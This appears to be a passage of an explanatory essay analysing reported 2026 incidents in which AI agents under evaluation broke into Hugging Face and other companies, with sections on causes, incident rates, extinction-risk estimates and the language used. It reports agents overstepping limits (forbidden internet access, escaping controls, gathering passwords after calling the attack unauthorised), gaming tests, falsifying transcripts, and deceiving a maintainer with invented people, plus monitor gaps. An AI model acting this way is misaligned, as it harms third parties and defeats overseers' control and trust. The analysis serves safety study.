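According to later reports, some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and arguably unauthorised, then joined it anyway. Early press accounts had made the agents sound innocent. On 29 July Fortune (2026) said in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later reports fit Carreira's remark better than the heading.

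The agents were trying to pass the test, but the two investigations differ on how the attack was supposed to help. OpenAI says a main reason for the attack was to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly hoped to find out how the scoring worked. Most already had the right answer, but they believed the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so breaking into another company didn't improve their scores.

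Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the episode a "rogue AI incident" and the message board "secret". OpenAI had not authorised the board, but in late May one of its teams had noticed an agent using such a board and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that discovery was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with these missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

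OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but no such monitor was running on these tests. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident.

The independent investigation also has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report. The tested agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale.

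### Dangerous agents or badly run tests?

Some people see the incidents as confirmation that agents that pursue goals are hard to control. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Nobody told the agents to attack. Some of them put aside their own tasks to collect access and passwords that might help the group. This behavior looks a lot like the instrumental convergence Bostrom described.

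OpenAI's findings about training support this reading. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and the training then reinforced the cheating. OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Still, cheating on a test is very different from seeking lasting power over people. Wijk and colleagues trace the attack on Hugging Face to the test and its scorer, not to a larger ambition.

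Others attribute the incidents to badly run tests. Before the incident at OpenAI, the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. All four incidents at Anthropic happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to thezvi, it later walked that letter back.

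Changing one thing at a time helps separate the two explanations. OpenAI kept the kind of task the same and changed the set-up around the model. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. AISI gave different models the same challenges, and five of the seven took no unsanctioned action. This suggests that the model matters too, though some of those five may have been unable to take such action rather than disinclined. AISI also found that faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

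The set-up and the model both contributed to the incidents, so there is little point in arguing over which one caused them. Blaming the testers is not very reassuring, because the people who run future systems will also misconfigure things and overlook warnings.

METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents more deeply. The investigators would ask whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The second question matters most for loss of control, and answering it may take months.

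### Why incidents don't give a probability of extinction

Calculating a probability of extinction from incidents would require knowing how often such incidents happen and how often one escalates until it kills everyone.

The frequency of these incidents is hard to estimate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later discovered that it had missed a fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but the larger search included many transcripts unrelated to hacking. Neither rate measures how often an agent in an ordinary office would break into another company.

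The chance that an incident leads to extinction is even harder to estimate, because no incident has done so. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1,000 independent runs pass without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be as high as about three in 1,000 per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the next 1,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. The next runs will probably also use more capable models, so the old record might not apply to them.

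Someone who thinks the incidents reveal dangerous agency has reason to raise their estimate of the chance that AI systems will pursue unintended goals. They still have to judge whether such a system could defeat determined efforts to stop it. OpenAI's agents didn't do so once staff began shutting down their runs. Those who blame the test set-ups can expect fewer accidents as testers improve, but that wouldn't show whether people could contain a much stronger system. Researchers are still working on how to make such judgements, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its research priorities.

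### "Wanted", "knew" and "escaped"

Words for mental states can be useful shorthand. Someone who says OpenAI's agents "wanted" to pass the test can predict that they would keep looking for a way through when ordinary methods failed. Someone who calls the behaviour a malfunction can predict much less. But "wanted" suggests a settled desire, and some agents changed course easily. One stopped on the grounds that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then continued after another agent posted "GO".

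"Knew" is harder to justify. It is safer to say what the agents wrote before they joined the attack, which is alarming enough.

OpenAI's agents can fairly be said to have "escaped", because they got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. AISI's agents did not escape, since the institute had given them internet access. The headline of Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* could suggest a breakout, but the article explains that no agent broke out of AISI's isolated test environment.

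Language that avoids mental states can also mislead. OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, referred to a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026), which sounds like something that happened without anyone causing it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". He rightly holds the institute responsible for its own test, but readers would not learn from his description that an agent had invented people to deceive a maintainer.

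In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior". In stories, a genie may grant a wish in a way that horrifies the person who made it. The term fits an agent that does harm to finish its assigned task, without implying that the agent hates anybody. It fits OpenAI's agents less well after they left their own tasks to help the group.

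One agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" and announced that it had found others. A model that has learned from human writing could produce words that sound this joyful without feeling anything. Wijk and colleagues could work out what the agents did next without deciding whether the excitement was real.
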